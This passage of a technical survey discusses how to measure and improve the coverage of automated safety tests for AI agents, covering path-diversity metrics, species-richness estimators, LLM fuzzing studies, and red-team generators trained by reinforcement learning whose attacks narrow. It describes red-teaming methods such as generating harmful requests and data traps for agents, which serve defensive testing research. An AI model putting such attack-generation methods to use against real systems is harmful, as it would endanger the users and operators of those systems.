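Counting distinct paths is a simple way to detect repetition. The ten runs contain five distinct paths. Jung and colleagues first collapse consecutive repeats, because an agent that reads two files in a row is not doing anything new. AAB and AB therefore count as the same path.

Counting distinct paths becomes less useful as paths get longer, because changing one step out of ten creates a new path. A generator can rearrange the same few tools and rarely produce the same path twice. STAC's 1,000 runs, 250 on each of four targets, produced 866 distinct sequences when counted separately for each target, but called only about one tool in seven.

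Jaccard overlap is a measure of how many tools two runs share:

Jaccard overlap = tools in both runs ÷ tools in either run

AB and CB share one tool out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. AB and CD share none, so their overlap is 0. The ten runs form 45 pairs, with an average overlap of 0.35. In Jung and colleagues' study, the median overlap between pairs of harmful runs found by their method was at most 0.065 for every target. Harmful runs found by the other methods also had low overlap.

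Two runs with low overlap can still contain the same failure. In one run, an agent might post private data in a chat channel that outsiders can read, and in another, it might put the data in a document that outsiders can open. The two runs may have no tools in common, but the mistake is the same. The measure also ignores order, so a run that calls tool A and then tool B would have an overlap of 1 with a run that calls B and then A.

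Lu and colleagues' trajectory distance does take order into account. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another:

trajectory distance = average of (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

The score is the average distance over all pairs of runs with the same user goal. If the ten runs all had the same goal and only tool names mattered, the distance would be 0 for two AB runs, 0.5 for AB and CB, and 1 for AB and CD, and the average would be 0.60. But Lu and colleagues also compare inputs. If all ten runs followed the path AB with a different contact and a different email each time, every call would count as different and the score would be 1. The measure therefore detects exact repetition, but a high score may only reflect different inputs, such as names and order numbers.

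### Transition entropy and the VISTA results

Transition entropy is about what comes next. For each tool i, Lu and colleagues calculate how often each tool j directly follows it, written pᵢⱼ. They calculate the entropy of these shares, divide by log₂ N and average over R, the set of tools that another call follows at least once:

transition entropy = (1 ÷ |R|) × Σᵢ (−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ ÷ log₂ N)

In the example, B always follows A, so A has an entropy of 0. D follows C twice and B follows C once, so C has an entropy of 0.92 bits. F and B each follow E once, so E has an entropy of 1 bit. Dividing by log₂ 6, or 2.58, gives 0, 0.36 and 0.39, which average about 0.25. This low score shows that the transitions are rigid, which the distribution entropy of 0.90 does not show.

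The average gives A, C and E equal weight, however often they occur. If the tester deletes all five AB runs, transition entropy rises from 0.25 to 0.37, even though testing no longer covers A. If the tester instead adds a run DF, which connects the drive and the calendar for the first time, it falls to 0.19, because D now enters the average with an entropy of 0. The measure is useful for spotting rigid routines, but a tester who tried to maximize it might avoid tests that try new tool combinations.

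Lu and colleagues applied their measures to a shopping agent with 13 tools and a customer service agent for an education company. They compared three kinds of simulated customer: one that looked up information through an API, one that used the company's web pages, and one that could do both. Each combination ran for 100 conversations. With GPT-5.4 as the customer, the results were:

| Agent | Customer uses | Transition entropy | Distribution entropy | Trajectory distance | Distinct failures found |
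|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | API | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 64 |
| Shopping | Web pages | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 69 |
| Shopping | Both | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 79 |
| Education | API | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Education | Web pages | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 24 |
| Education | Both | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 34 |

The two kinds of entropy rank the agents in opposite order. The education agent spread its calls more evenly over its tools but called them in a more predictable order. If a tester reported only one score, the choice of score would determine which agent appeared more thoroughly tested.

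For each agent, the customer that could do both had the highest coverage scores and found the most failures. Lu and colleagues suggest that these scores could therefore serve as an easier substitute for looking for failures. The evidence for this is weak. The best entropy scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the next best, which could easily be chance. The customers also behaved differently in ways unrelated to coverage. In one shopping conversation, the customer that used only web pages volunteered account details, which helped the agent complete a return. The customer that could do both gave just the order number, and the agent failed to find the order. More natural replies could explain some of the extra failures without any change in the range of tools.

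### Estimating how many paths remain

If an agent has six tools and makes exactly two calls, each to a different tool, a tester can list all 30 ordered paths. Most agents decide how many calls to make, so the list can keep growing, and there is no obvious total number of paths to measure coverage against.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species in a rainforest. They identify the animals they catch and estimate how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the path the input takes through the software corresponds to the animal's species.

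Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rarest discoveries contain almost all the information about what remains undiscovered. A fuzzer that has seen every known path many times has probably found nearly everything it can find, but if it has seen many paths only once, more probably remain undiscovered. Here n is the number of runs, d is the number of distinct paths, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the example, n = 10, d = 5, f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1.

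The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next run follows a new path:

chance of a new path ≈ f₁ ÷ n = 3/10 = 30%

We can see why this works by comparing each run's path with those of the other nine. Three of the ten runs took paths that no other run took (EF, CB and EB), so each of these paths would have been new if its run had come last.

The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of paths:

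total paths ≈ d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 5 + 9/2 = 9.5

Böhme's full version multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which lowers the result to 9.05. Ecologists usually treat Chao1 as a lower bound, because the data contain too little information about very rare species to determine their number. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines 12 other estimators. Two estimators that Böhme describes, the first- and second-order jackknife, give 7.7 and 9.4 for the ten runs.

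In Böhme's main illustration, a fuzzer tested an image library for a week. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million. The estimated share of reachable paths already found, based on Chao1, was 77.6%. That share rose to about 98% after 24 hours, and six more days of testing raised it only to 99.7%. A tester with these estimates would have known to continue after 12 hours and could reasonably have stopped after 24.

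Agent tests are far smaller, so the estimates are less reliable. Böhme cites a proof that Good–Turing's mean squared error is below 1/n, which allows a typical error of up to 32 percentage points with ten runs and 6 points with 250. Chao1's estimate can change even more because of a single repeated path. If 250 long runs include one path that appears twice and 248 that appear once, it estimates about 31,000 paths. If a second path also appears twice, the estimate drops to about 15,400.

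Grouping similar paths makes repeats more common and the estimates steadier. Böhme's fuzzer did this by treating slightly different paths as the same. Someone testing agents could group paths by the services they use, but would then be estimating the number of groups rather than paths. With a very small sample, the estimate can still be wrong after grouping. The ten example runs fall into five groups with the same frequencies as before, so Chao1 again gives 9.5, although two calls can involve only six different sets of services.

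A tester can also use the rule of three to decide when to stop. If the last n conversations revealed nothing new, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3/n of future conversations will. A tester willing to accept a 2% chance that each future conversation reveals something new therefore needs 150 conversations in a row without a discovery. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting data on an agent's decisions, and warns that the count has to restart when the mix of tasks changes.

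The rule also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good, which makes the stated confidence too high. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimate of the chance of an unseen failure that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

### What the estimates leave out

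The Chao1 estimate for the example is about 9.5 paths, although the tools allow 30 ordered paths. More runs would not necessarily close the gap, because Chao1 estimates how many paths this generator would eventually produce if it kept writing scenarios in the same way and the target kept responding in the same way.

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next run follows a new path. This chance is the sum of pᵢ over all the paths not yet seen, where pᵢ is the probability that the next run follows path i. A path that the generator never proposes and the target never takes on its own has a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Chao1 has the same limitation because it uses only how often the observed paths occur.

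Suppose this testing setup could produce nine paths and never the other 21. After enough runs, the Good–Turing estimate would approach zero and the Chao1 estimate would settle at nine. The tester would seem to have covered every path, but would have covered only 9 of 30. Böhme states explicitly that the estimates apply only to the fuzzer's own search space.

This makes the estimates too low for a generator with strong preferences. In the example of the three tool chains, the reference model would almost certainly produce all three in 250 runs. After the strongest sharpening by preference training, the model would probably produce the first chain about 242 times, the second about 8 times and the third never. Good–Turing would then put the chance of a new chain at zero, and Chao1 would put the total number of chains at two. Both models would look equally well explored, even though the sharpened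 one had missed a chain.

The estimates also assume that the probabilities stay roughly the same throughout testing, but a generator that learns from earlier results changes them. Böhme tested the effect of this with a fuzzer that also adapts, running ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs, and found that the estimation error shrank as the fuzzer tried more inputs. A few hundred agent scenarios may be too few for the error to shrink in the same way.

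The estimates are still useful for deciding whether to keep running the same generator. If the Good–Turing estimate is near zero, more scenarios from that generator will add little, and the tester should change the generator or the prompt. To find out what a generator never proposes, a tester needs a list of possible paths or a second source of tests.

A complete list has the opposite fault, because it includes all the meaningless combinations. The number of paths worth testing in the example could be anywhere up to 30, and it can't be worked out from either the count of 30 or the estimate of 9.5.

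Chen and colleagues derive safety rules from an existing benchmark, generate a second set of test cases, and measure the uncovered rate, the share of these new cases that the rules fail to handle. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate was 56.4% for cases from their own method and 31.8% for cases from a simpler baseline called DirectGen. Both comparisons used the same benchmark, so how complete it seemed depended on how the new cases were generated. An uncovered rate can prove that gaps exist, but a low rate may only mean that the new cases miss the same failures as the benchmark.

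### Combining measures into one score

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* combines five kinds of coverage. The ten runs determine the first two. For the other three, suppose the runs reached ten distinct states, tried 3 of 12 extreme input values and used one of the two language models that the agent supports.

| Part | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called ÷ tools available | 6/6 = 1.00 |
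| Path | Distinct paths ÷ estimated total paths | 5/9.5 = 0.53 |
| State | 1 − e^(−s/λ), for s distinct states reached and λ expected | 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63 |
| Boundary | Extreme input values tried ÷ extreme values identified | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Model | Language models tested ÷ models the agent should support | 1/2 = 0.50 |

A state here is a simplified description of where the agent is in its task, what it has stored and what the conversation contains. Since the number of states has no fixed limit, each new one adds less to the score than the one before. The tester sets λ, the expected number of states, from experience, so the score depends partly on that choice. Lowering λ from ten to five, for example, would raise the score from 0.63 to 0.86.

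The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, which is the fifth root of their product. In the example it is 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.58. The geometric mean penalizes imbalance between the parts, and a zero in any part makes the overall score zero. Bhardwaj also allows the parts to have different weights.

Path coverage uses Chao1 for its denominator, so it also fails to account for paths that the generator never proposes. It can also fall when the tests cover more paths. If an eleventh run follows the new path DF, d rises to 6 and f₁ to 4, so the estimated total rises from 9.5 to 14 and path coverage drops from 53% to 43%. Bhardwaj acknowledges these temporary drops and shows that they fade as the number of observed paths grows. The formula is also undefined when no path appears exactly twice, because f₂ is then zero. Böhme gives an alternative for that case,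 d + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

For agents whose steps follow an explicit map, Bhardwaj also suggests using the number of paths on the map, up to a chosen length, as the denominator, so that it doesn't depend on the generator. None of the score's five parts directly measures how many pairs of services the tests combine. *AgentAssay* also proposes that test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults, which could be false even if the score describes coverage well.

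### The missing standard

Practitioners have no widely accepted standard, so they rely on judgments that vary by project, according to Huo and colleagues. They pick edge cases, sample recorded runs, group similar user requests, or set a failure rate they will accept. Two teams can therefore both call an agent well tested after measuring different things.

Conventional software has more established measures, which developers can apply to the ordinary code around an agent's language model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and carries it out. The developers' own tests ran 44% of the lines in this code on average, from 5% in one agent to 93% in another. The tests also caught 34% of the artificial faults that the researchers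 planted in it. Even full code coverage wouldn't show that the tests had combined many services, because the same few lines may handle every tool call.

The results AI companies publish about their models often concern types of behavior. In its summary of results for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports how often the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests and how well it resisted prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). The summary for Claude Opus 5 compares Anthropic's models on similar tests. These figures help readers judge how a model behaves in the situations tested, but a refusal rate doesn't show which tools those situations involved.

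A large test program can still cover few tool combinations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, about two for each of roughly 1,150 handwritten scenarios, scored on roughly 30 kinds of behavior. Depending on the tools in each scenario, the sessions could cover thousands of cross-service pairs or repeatedly use email and files. To tell which, a tester would need the executed tool calls from every session and a list of the tools available.

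## What asking for unusual tests achieves

If a generator keeps proposing familiar tests, the simplest remedy is to ask it for unfamiliar ones. A tester can reword the prompt, add examples, list what earlier tests covered, or change how randomly the model picks its words. Fuzzing researchers had a similar problem before agents became common, and tried several of these remedies. Language models tend to write ordinary programs, which seldom reach code that users haven't already exercised.

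### Asking for strange programs

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, used language models to test PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks. In one experiment, they asked ChatGPT for short programs, each meant to use one of 50 PyTorch functions. One prompt asked for typical usage, and five others asked for something unusual. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and called the intended function. Valid programs often called other functions too, so the total numbers of functions called exceed 50.

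| Kind of program requested | Functions covered by valid programs | Valid programs | Valid share | Lines of library code covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical usage | 102 | 2,298 | 55% | 20,454 |
| Unlike the training data | 190 | 2,306 | 48% | 21,077 |
| Very creative | 201 | 2,104 | 44% | 20,971 |
| Unconventional | 212 | 2,038 | 42% | 20,759 |
| Rarely used in practice | 200 | 2,056 | 42% | 20,759 |
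| Very strange | 181 | 1,735 | 36% | 20,377 |

Asking for programs unlike the training data raised the number of functions by 86%. The number of valid programs hardly changed, so the gain came from more variety among them. ChatGPT probably couldn't identify what was in its training data. The phrase more likely worked as a general request for something unusual, since the other wordings had similar effects.

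The number of lines covered rose by at most 3%. Some of the covered lines probably run whenever PyTorch loads, which would hide part of the gain. Still, the programs covered nearly twice as many functions without reaching much deeper into the library. Similarly, a stray call to an unusual tool would raise an agent's tool coverage without testing much more of the agent's behavior.

More unusual programs also failed more often. In fuzzing, these failures are easy to see because a broken program stops with an error. An implausible agent scenario, however, may run to the end in a simulator and produce a spurious failure.

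### Showing rare examples

FuzzGPT, the main method in the same study, gives the model examples of unusual code. Deng and colleagues collected 1,750 snippets from PyTorch's bug reports and 633 from TensorFlow's. They put six randomly chosen snippets in each prompt and asked the model to describe a possible bug before writing a program that might trigger it.

TitanFuzz, an earlier tool than FuzzGPT, doesn't use such examples. When both tools used the same model to write 25 programs per function, FuzzGPT covered 32,305 lines of PyTorch code and TitanFuzz covered 22,584. But FuzzGPT's valid programs reached slightly fewer functions, 1,296 compared with 1,329. The examples thus had almost the opposite effect to asking for strange programs, since the tests ran more of the library's code without reaching more of its functions.

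One generated program copied an array in TensorFlow and then changed the original. On a CPU, the copy changed too, and Google's security team confirmed the bug as a vulnerability. People rarely write those steps in that order. The model wrote them that way after describing a possible problem with how the two arrays share memory.

Rerunning the historical programs would have found only two of the 49 new bugs that developers confirmed, so the model was not just repeating old bugs. Coverage was lowest with no examples, rose as the researchers added some, and then fell as they added more. They suspect that too many examples distract the model or make its output less varied.

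For agents, the equivalent would be a collection of past failures involving unusual combinations of tools. A new service has no such history, so this remedy is hardest to use where testers expect the bias to be worst. The model writing the tests can also start to overuse the services in the examples.

### Testing a system the model barely knows

When a model has seen little of the system it is testing, most of the tests it writes can be invalid or duplicates. Huang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *LLMs are All You Need*, studied tests for Mojo, a new programming language that resembles Python and can use its libraries. They found that only about 25% of the programs GPT-4o wrote were valid Mojo and not duplicates. GPT-4o's tests reached 25.6% of the functions in Mojo's official library.

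The researchers then built a system around a smaller model, Llama 2, which they trained on about 1,500 samples of Mojo syntax and documentation and 300 bug reports. Its programs were valid 98% of the time, and its tests reached 77.3% of the library's functions. The system also changed its prompts and tests in response to results, so training may not explain the whole gain.

The generated tests often imported Python libraries instead of using Mojo's own. Huang and colleagues suspect this came from their prompts and training data, which had stressed the link between the two languages. They reduced that emphasis so the system wouldn't rely too much on Python. The Python imports were useful at least once, when a test that used a Python library exposed a bug in how Mojo handles its arrays.

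A model can't reliably produce unusual but valid tests without information about what valid use looks like. Agent testers have an advantage here because MCP servers describe their tools and list the inputs each one takes. A generator can use those descriptions even for a service that wasn't in its training data.

### Choosing the combination for the model

Fuzzing methods have since come to rely less on the wording of the prompt. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, describes systems that use the results of earlier tests, search for better generators, or train a model specifically to write tests.

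PromptFuzz, which Lyu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation*, developed for libraries written in C and C++, no longer lets the model decide which functions to combine. Each prompt names a set of functions, five by default, and asks for a program that uses them. Ordinary software picks the functions and gives each one a score, called its energy:

energy = (1 − c) ÷ ((1 + s) × (1 + p))

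Here c is the share of the function's branches (the routes that code can take at a decision point) that tests have already run, s is the number of saved programs that call the function, and p is the number of prompts that have named it. A function that no test has touched has an energy of 1. If tests have run half of a function's branches, four saved programs call it and nine prompts have named it, its energy is 0.5 ÷ (5 × 10) = 0.01. PromptFuzz is more likely to pick functions with higher energy.

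Favoring neglected functions could easily produce sets of unrelated functions. To avoid this, PromptFuzz also looks for saved programs that pass data between several functions and reach new branches. It builds new sets from the functions in these programs by adding a function, swapping one, or merging two sets.

On 14 libraries, PromptFuzz's tests ran 40% of all branches. OSS-Fuzz, a collection of tests written by people, and Hopper, an automatic tool that doesn't use a language model, each ran about 25%. PromptFuzz generated 41,080 programs for $63 in model fees and kept 3,785 (9%). The coverage figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from naming combinations of functions in the prompt.

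Higher coverage also doesn't guarantee that a test will detect a failure. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list. A test can run every line of the function and confirm that the result is sorted without detecting that the function also changed the original list.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a token normally has probability p, a temperature of T makes its probability proportional to p^(1/T). Temperatures above 1 therefore make rare tokens more likely.

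If temperature worked on whole answers, it could undo the sharpening from preference training. In the earlier example of three tool chains, an exponent of 2 cut the rarest chain's share from 10% to 2%. A temperature of 2 would restore it to 10%, and a temperature of 1.4 would raise it to about 5%.

Temperature affects every token, including those that spell tool names, account numbers and the punctuation of a structured file. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that a preference-trained model at a temperature of 1.4 wrote more varied but less fluent text, with errors in individual tokens. Such an error may only look odd in a story, but in a test scenario it can produce the name of a tool that doesn't exist.

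Moderate increases in sampling temperature leave much of the repetition in place. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a word task designed to measure divergent thinking, at temperatures of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. On average, each model's ten most common words still made up 25.5% of its output. Editing the models' weights lowered that share by 10 percentage points, but a tester who can only send prompts to a model can't make such edits.

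Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite another result from Liu's study of preference training. For 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set, the trained model's answers to a given question all had the same meaning. Some of this agreement is welcome because the questions are factual. But if a model gives nearly all its probability to one idea, a moderately higher temperature will mostly change the wording.

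### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality explanation, suggest a remedy called verbalized sampling. The model writes several answers in one response and gives each a probability, and the tester draws from the list. A model asked for one joke tends to give its most likely joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities makes it describe a range. This may work because models are often better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it, a pattern that *String Seed of Thought* (2025) finds in several earlier studies.

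Part of the benefit may come simply from writing the answers together, because the model then has its earlier answers in context. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that request one or two answers at a time with a prompt that requests all of them at once. Requesting all of them at once gave the most varied set.

The same study found that the model giving the most varied answers differed from request to request. The researchers collected 50 answers per request, added up the quality scores of the distinct ones and divided by the highest possible total. On 1,000 open-ended requests, the best single model out of 18 scored 23.8%. Picking the best model for each request would have raised the score to 33.0%, but a tester would need to know in advance which model to pick. Software trained to predict the best model scored 26.3% in tests on some of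 these requests. Rotating between models could therefore give testers more variety, though probably less than the 33.0% suggests.

These requests were for short answers, such as jokes, countries and memory aids. A test scenario is much longer, with its own user request and starting state, so a generator may struggle to write 50 complete scenarios in one response. A tester could instead ask for 50 one-line ideas, choose among them and have the generator expand each choice separately.

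### Listing earlier tests

A generator that writes one test at a time can also avoid repetition if the prompt includes the earlier tests. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing agents, combines such a list with a grid of possible harms. For each agent and each broad category of harm, GPT-5 first writes six specific outcomes. Under leaks of sensitive data, for example, one outcome might be revealing a password. GPT-5 then writes five tests for each outcome. Each new prompt includes the earlier tests for that outcome and an instruction to use a different path or a different trap in the data the agent reads. In some of these tests, the user asks for something harmful.

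The researchers used 16 agents built from 12 services with 123 tools, and tested each agent for four categories of harm. They counted the distinct planned paths in each set of 30 tests:

| How GPT-5 wrote the 30 tests | Distinct planned paths |
|---|---|
| Independently, given only the harm category | 15.6 |
| Independently, given one of six outcomes | 18.3 |
| Given one of six outcomes and the earlier tests | 28.4 |

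The grid alone added 2.7 paths, and showing the list of earlier tests added another 10.1. The last two methods differ only in the list, so the second gain is good evidence that the list reduces repetition.

Zhou and colleagues report about twice as many paths and 2.5 times as many outcomes, but the gain in outcomes depends on how many the tester requests. In the main comparison, SIRAJ requested six outcomes, while 30 independent tests without a grid produced 6.68 distinct outcomes. SIRAJ exceeded the independent tests when the researchers requested more outcomes, up to 15. At five tests per outcome, 15 outcomes would require 75 tests instead of 30.

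The study also compares SIRAJ with a fixed benchmark, which averaged 5.8 distinct paths per agent and category. SIRAJ averaged more, mostly because it had 1,920 tests and the benchmark had 429. When the researchers randomly reduced SIRAJ to 429 tests, its average fell to 6.6.

Two paths count as distinct if they differ by a single tool. A score of 28.4 out of 30 therefore shows that the generator rarely repeated an exact path, but not that it reached neglected tools or pairs of tools. The score also counts planned paths, which agents do not always complete. When a GPT-5-mini agent caused harm, it carried out the full planned path in 63.5% of cases.

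The researchers also asked GPT-5 to choose a practical combination of services for each agent, such as social media and travel. If GPT-5 left out a combination as impractical, no agent had it and no test could cover it. The list only affected the tests for agents that GPT-5 had already put together, so it couldn't correct this bias.

The lists in SIRAJ contain at most four earlier tests. A tester who wanted 250 different scenarios would have to put as many as 249 earlier ones in a prompt, or include only their paths. The generator would also have to write the scenarios one after another rather than all at once.

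### Working through the tool list

A grid can instead list the tools. Commercial testing products already use other kinds of grid. Promptfoo, for example, organizes its tests by plugin, attack strategy and target, according to *GreyZone* (2026). The clearest results for a list of tools come from *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), a study from Apple. *Agent Seer* gave its generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only each tool's name, description and inputs. The generator wrote ordinary tasks to check whether an agent works, not scenarios that look for harm.

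The researchers used seven MCP servers, each with its own set of tools. In the prompts, they told the model how many tools there were and asked for scenarios that together used all of them. If the first round missed any tools, they listed those in a second prompt and asked for more scenarios.

| Server | Tools | Tools used | Scenarios | Average calls per scenario | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
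| Illustrator (drawing) | 64 | 36 | 27 | 3.3 | 2,016 |
| Selenium (web browsing) | 56 | 56 | 34 | 9.7 | 1,540 |
| Redis (data storage) | 47 | 47 | 96 | 1.3 | 1,081 |
| Git (version control) | 33 | 33 | 72 | 2.2 | 528 |
| Elasticsearch (search) | 20 | 20 | 42 | 1.9 | 190 |
| Slack (chat) | 16 | 16 | 33 | 1.4 | 120 |
| Filesystem (files) | 14 | 14 | 33 | 2.0 | 91 |

The scenarios used every tool on six of the servers, but only 56% of the 64 tools on the largest, Illustrator. Karumuri and colleagues suggest that larger servers need a method that deliberately picks tools that haven't been used yet. Size may not be the only reason for the low coverage, though. Illustrator also had the fewest scenarios of any server, although their roughly 90 calls would have been enough to use every tool once. Selenium, which has nearly as many tools, reached full coverage partly because its scenarios were long.

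Selenium's scenarios covered every tool, but unevenly. Its Gini coefficient was 0.68, because most scenarios repeated the same few steps for opening and navigating pages. Illustrator's coefficient was much lower, at 0.33, but it must leave out the unused tools. Since 44% of Illustrator's tools were never used, including them would make the coefficient at least 0.44.

Pair coverage was far lower than tool coverage. The scenarios used 222 of the 250 tools (89%), but only 781 of the 5,566 distinct pairs that the seven servers allow (about 14%). Two tools counted as a pair if they appeared in the same scenario, in any order. One reason for the low pair coverage is that only 138 of the 337 scenarios used more than one tool. A generator can satisfy a request to use every tool by writing one short task for each.

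Even the 14% figure excludes combinations of tools from different services, which are of most concern here, because each scenario stayed within one server. If one agent had all seven servers, its 250 tools would form 31,125 pairs, and the same scenarios would cover 2.5% of them.

Tool-use scores were also lower when the prompts asked for novelty. Half of the prompts asked for simple everyday tasks, and the other half for "novel, and complex" ones. A language model judged whether the right tools were called, in the right order and with the right inputs. The average score it gave was 0.95 for the simple tasks and 0.88 for the complex ones. The complex tasks also involved more steps, so novelty alone may not explain the difference.

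In three Git scenarios, the generator called tools that the server did not offer. All three, including "fetch" and "revert", are real Git commands, so the model had probably learned them in training. This is direct evidence that familiar knowledge can override a tool list, but it affected only 3 of 893 calls. A tester can catch such errors by checking each name against the list, but will find it much harder to notice that a generator has left out an unfamiliar combination of available tools.

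### Why combinations are harder than tools

Prompting can bring neglected tools into use, at least on servers with a few dozen tools. The tester can simply count the tools, name those that are missing and ask again. Jung and colleagues' two prompted methods used much smaller shares of a larger set of 914 tools, 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. Neither method works through a list of unused tools, so a prompt that did might reach more of them.

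Covering every pair of tools takes far more prompts. The 914 tools form 417,241 pairs if order doesn't matter. A prompt that names five tools, as in PromptFuzz, covers at most ten pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 41,725 prompts. PromptFuzz generated about that many programs for $63, but an agent scenario also needs a simulated environment, a run of the target and a judge. Much of this effort would be wasted on pairs with no sensible use.

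Covering every pair of services is a more realistic goal. Thirty services form 435 pairs, so a tester could ask for one scenario for each and check that every pair appears. The generator could then no longer avoid unfamiliar services, but it could still pick the most familiar tools within them. *Agent Seer* never combined services, and in SIRAJ, GPT-5 decided which services belonged together, so neither study shows that prompting can cover unfamiliar combinations across a large set of services.

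## What happens when the search learns from its own successes

A tester can also use the results to guide the search, either by training the generator with reinforcement learning or by leaving it unchanged and having it rewrite its best tests. Both methods can find more failures, but they can also narrow the search, even if post-training has already narrowed it. If the generator is rewarded only for finding failures, it can do well by repeating the first test that worked.

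Most of the evidence comes from tests of chatbots without tools, in which the generator writes a harmful request and a judge reads the reply.

### Why a reward for success narrows the search

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) explain in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training can favor one kind of test over another that is equally good. Suppose 30% of a generator's tests are of kind A and 10% are of kind B. Both kinds always expose a failure, and the other 60% of tests never do. The generator writes A three times as often, so A earns three times as many rewards.

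Let p be the share of a kind of test, and let a be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. In an idealized version of training,

rate of change of log(p_A ÷ p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

With a reward of 1 for exposing a failure and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, which is positive, so A pulls ahead of B. If we treat all the unsuccessful tests as one kind, the same equation gives the later shares:

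| Stage of training | Kind A | Kind B | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Later | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Later still | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The success rate rises from 40% to 99%, but the generator now writes A 24 times as often as B. A tester who looked only at the success rate would miss this imbalance.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, two common training methods end up with a single option without this penalty. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy in training. The penalty also preserves the original model's preferences, so a generator that started out favoring email would continue to favor it. Under the earlier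 formula for preference training, A would stay three times as common as B without typicality bias.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how common that outcome is in the current batch. In theory, A and B would then end up equally common. In a simple grid task with several equally good answers, this reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. To use this method on agents, a tester would have to decide which scenarios count as the same outcome, for example those that combine the same services. The method also can't reward a combination that the generator never tries.

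### Three training runs that lost variety

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a generator and a target, and the generator's tests narrowed to a small set of framings. The researchers tried two remedies that make the generator choose individual tokens more randomly. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

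Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with different models and measured it after every update. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. For each update, the generator wrote 16 tests for each of 96 harmful behaviors and earned a reward only for tests that succeeded. After every second update, Tava trained the target to refuse the tests that had worked.

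To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight tests for each of 26 other behaviors and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of tests for the same behavior. Dividing this by the untrained generator's average gives the share of variety that remains. Tava decided in advance to report a loss of diversity only if the share and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the success rate had risen by at least ten percentage points. Other conditions covered the validity of the tests and whether the target had begun refusing harmless requests.

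| Run | Variety after 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 | Success rate, untrained → after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

The success rates are for each generator's first test of a behavior against the original target. All three runs met the criterion after 24 updates, but none did at the two earlier checks. In two runs, variety rose at first, reaching 1.66 times its initial level in one of them. A tester who measured variety only once, early in training, could have concluded that training made the tests more varied.

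Tava's decision to stop makes the result look more certain than it is. After 22 updates, the whole confidence interval was below 0.75 in every run, and Tava then decided to end training after the check at 24 updates, partly because of the budget. Variety fluctuated during training, and in Run 1 it had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava drew new samples for the last check, but that doesn't fully correct for the choice of when to stop.

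The tests also became longer, and longer tests tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared tests of similar length, the remaining variety was 0.68 to 0.72. The intervals around these estimates extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so the evidence that some variety was lost is stronger than the evidence that more than a quarter was lost.

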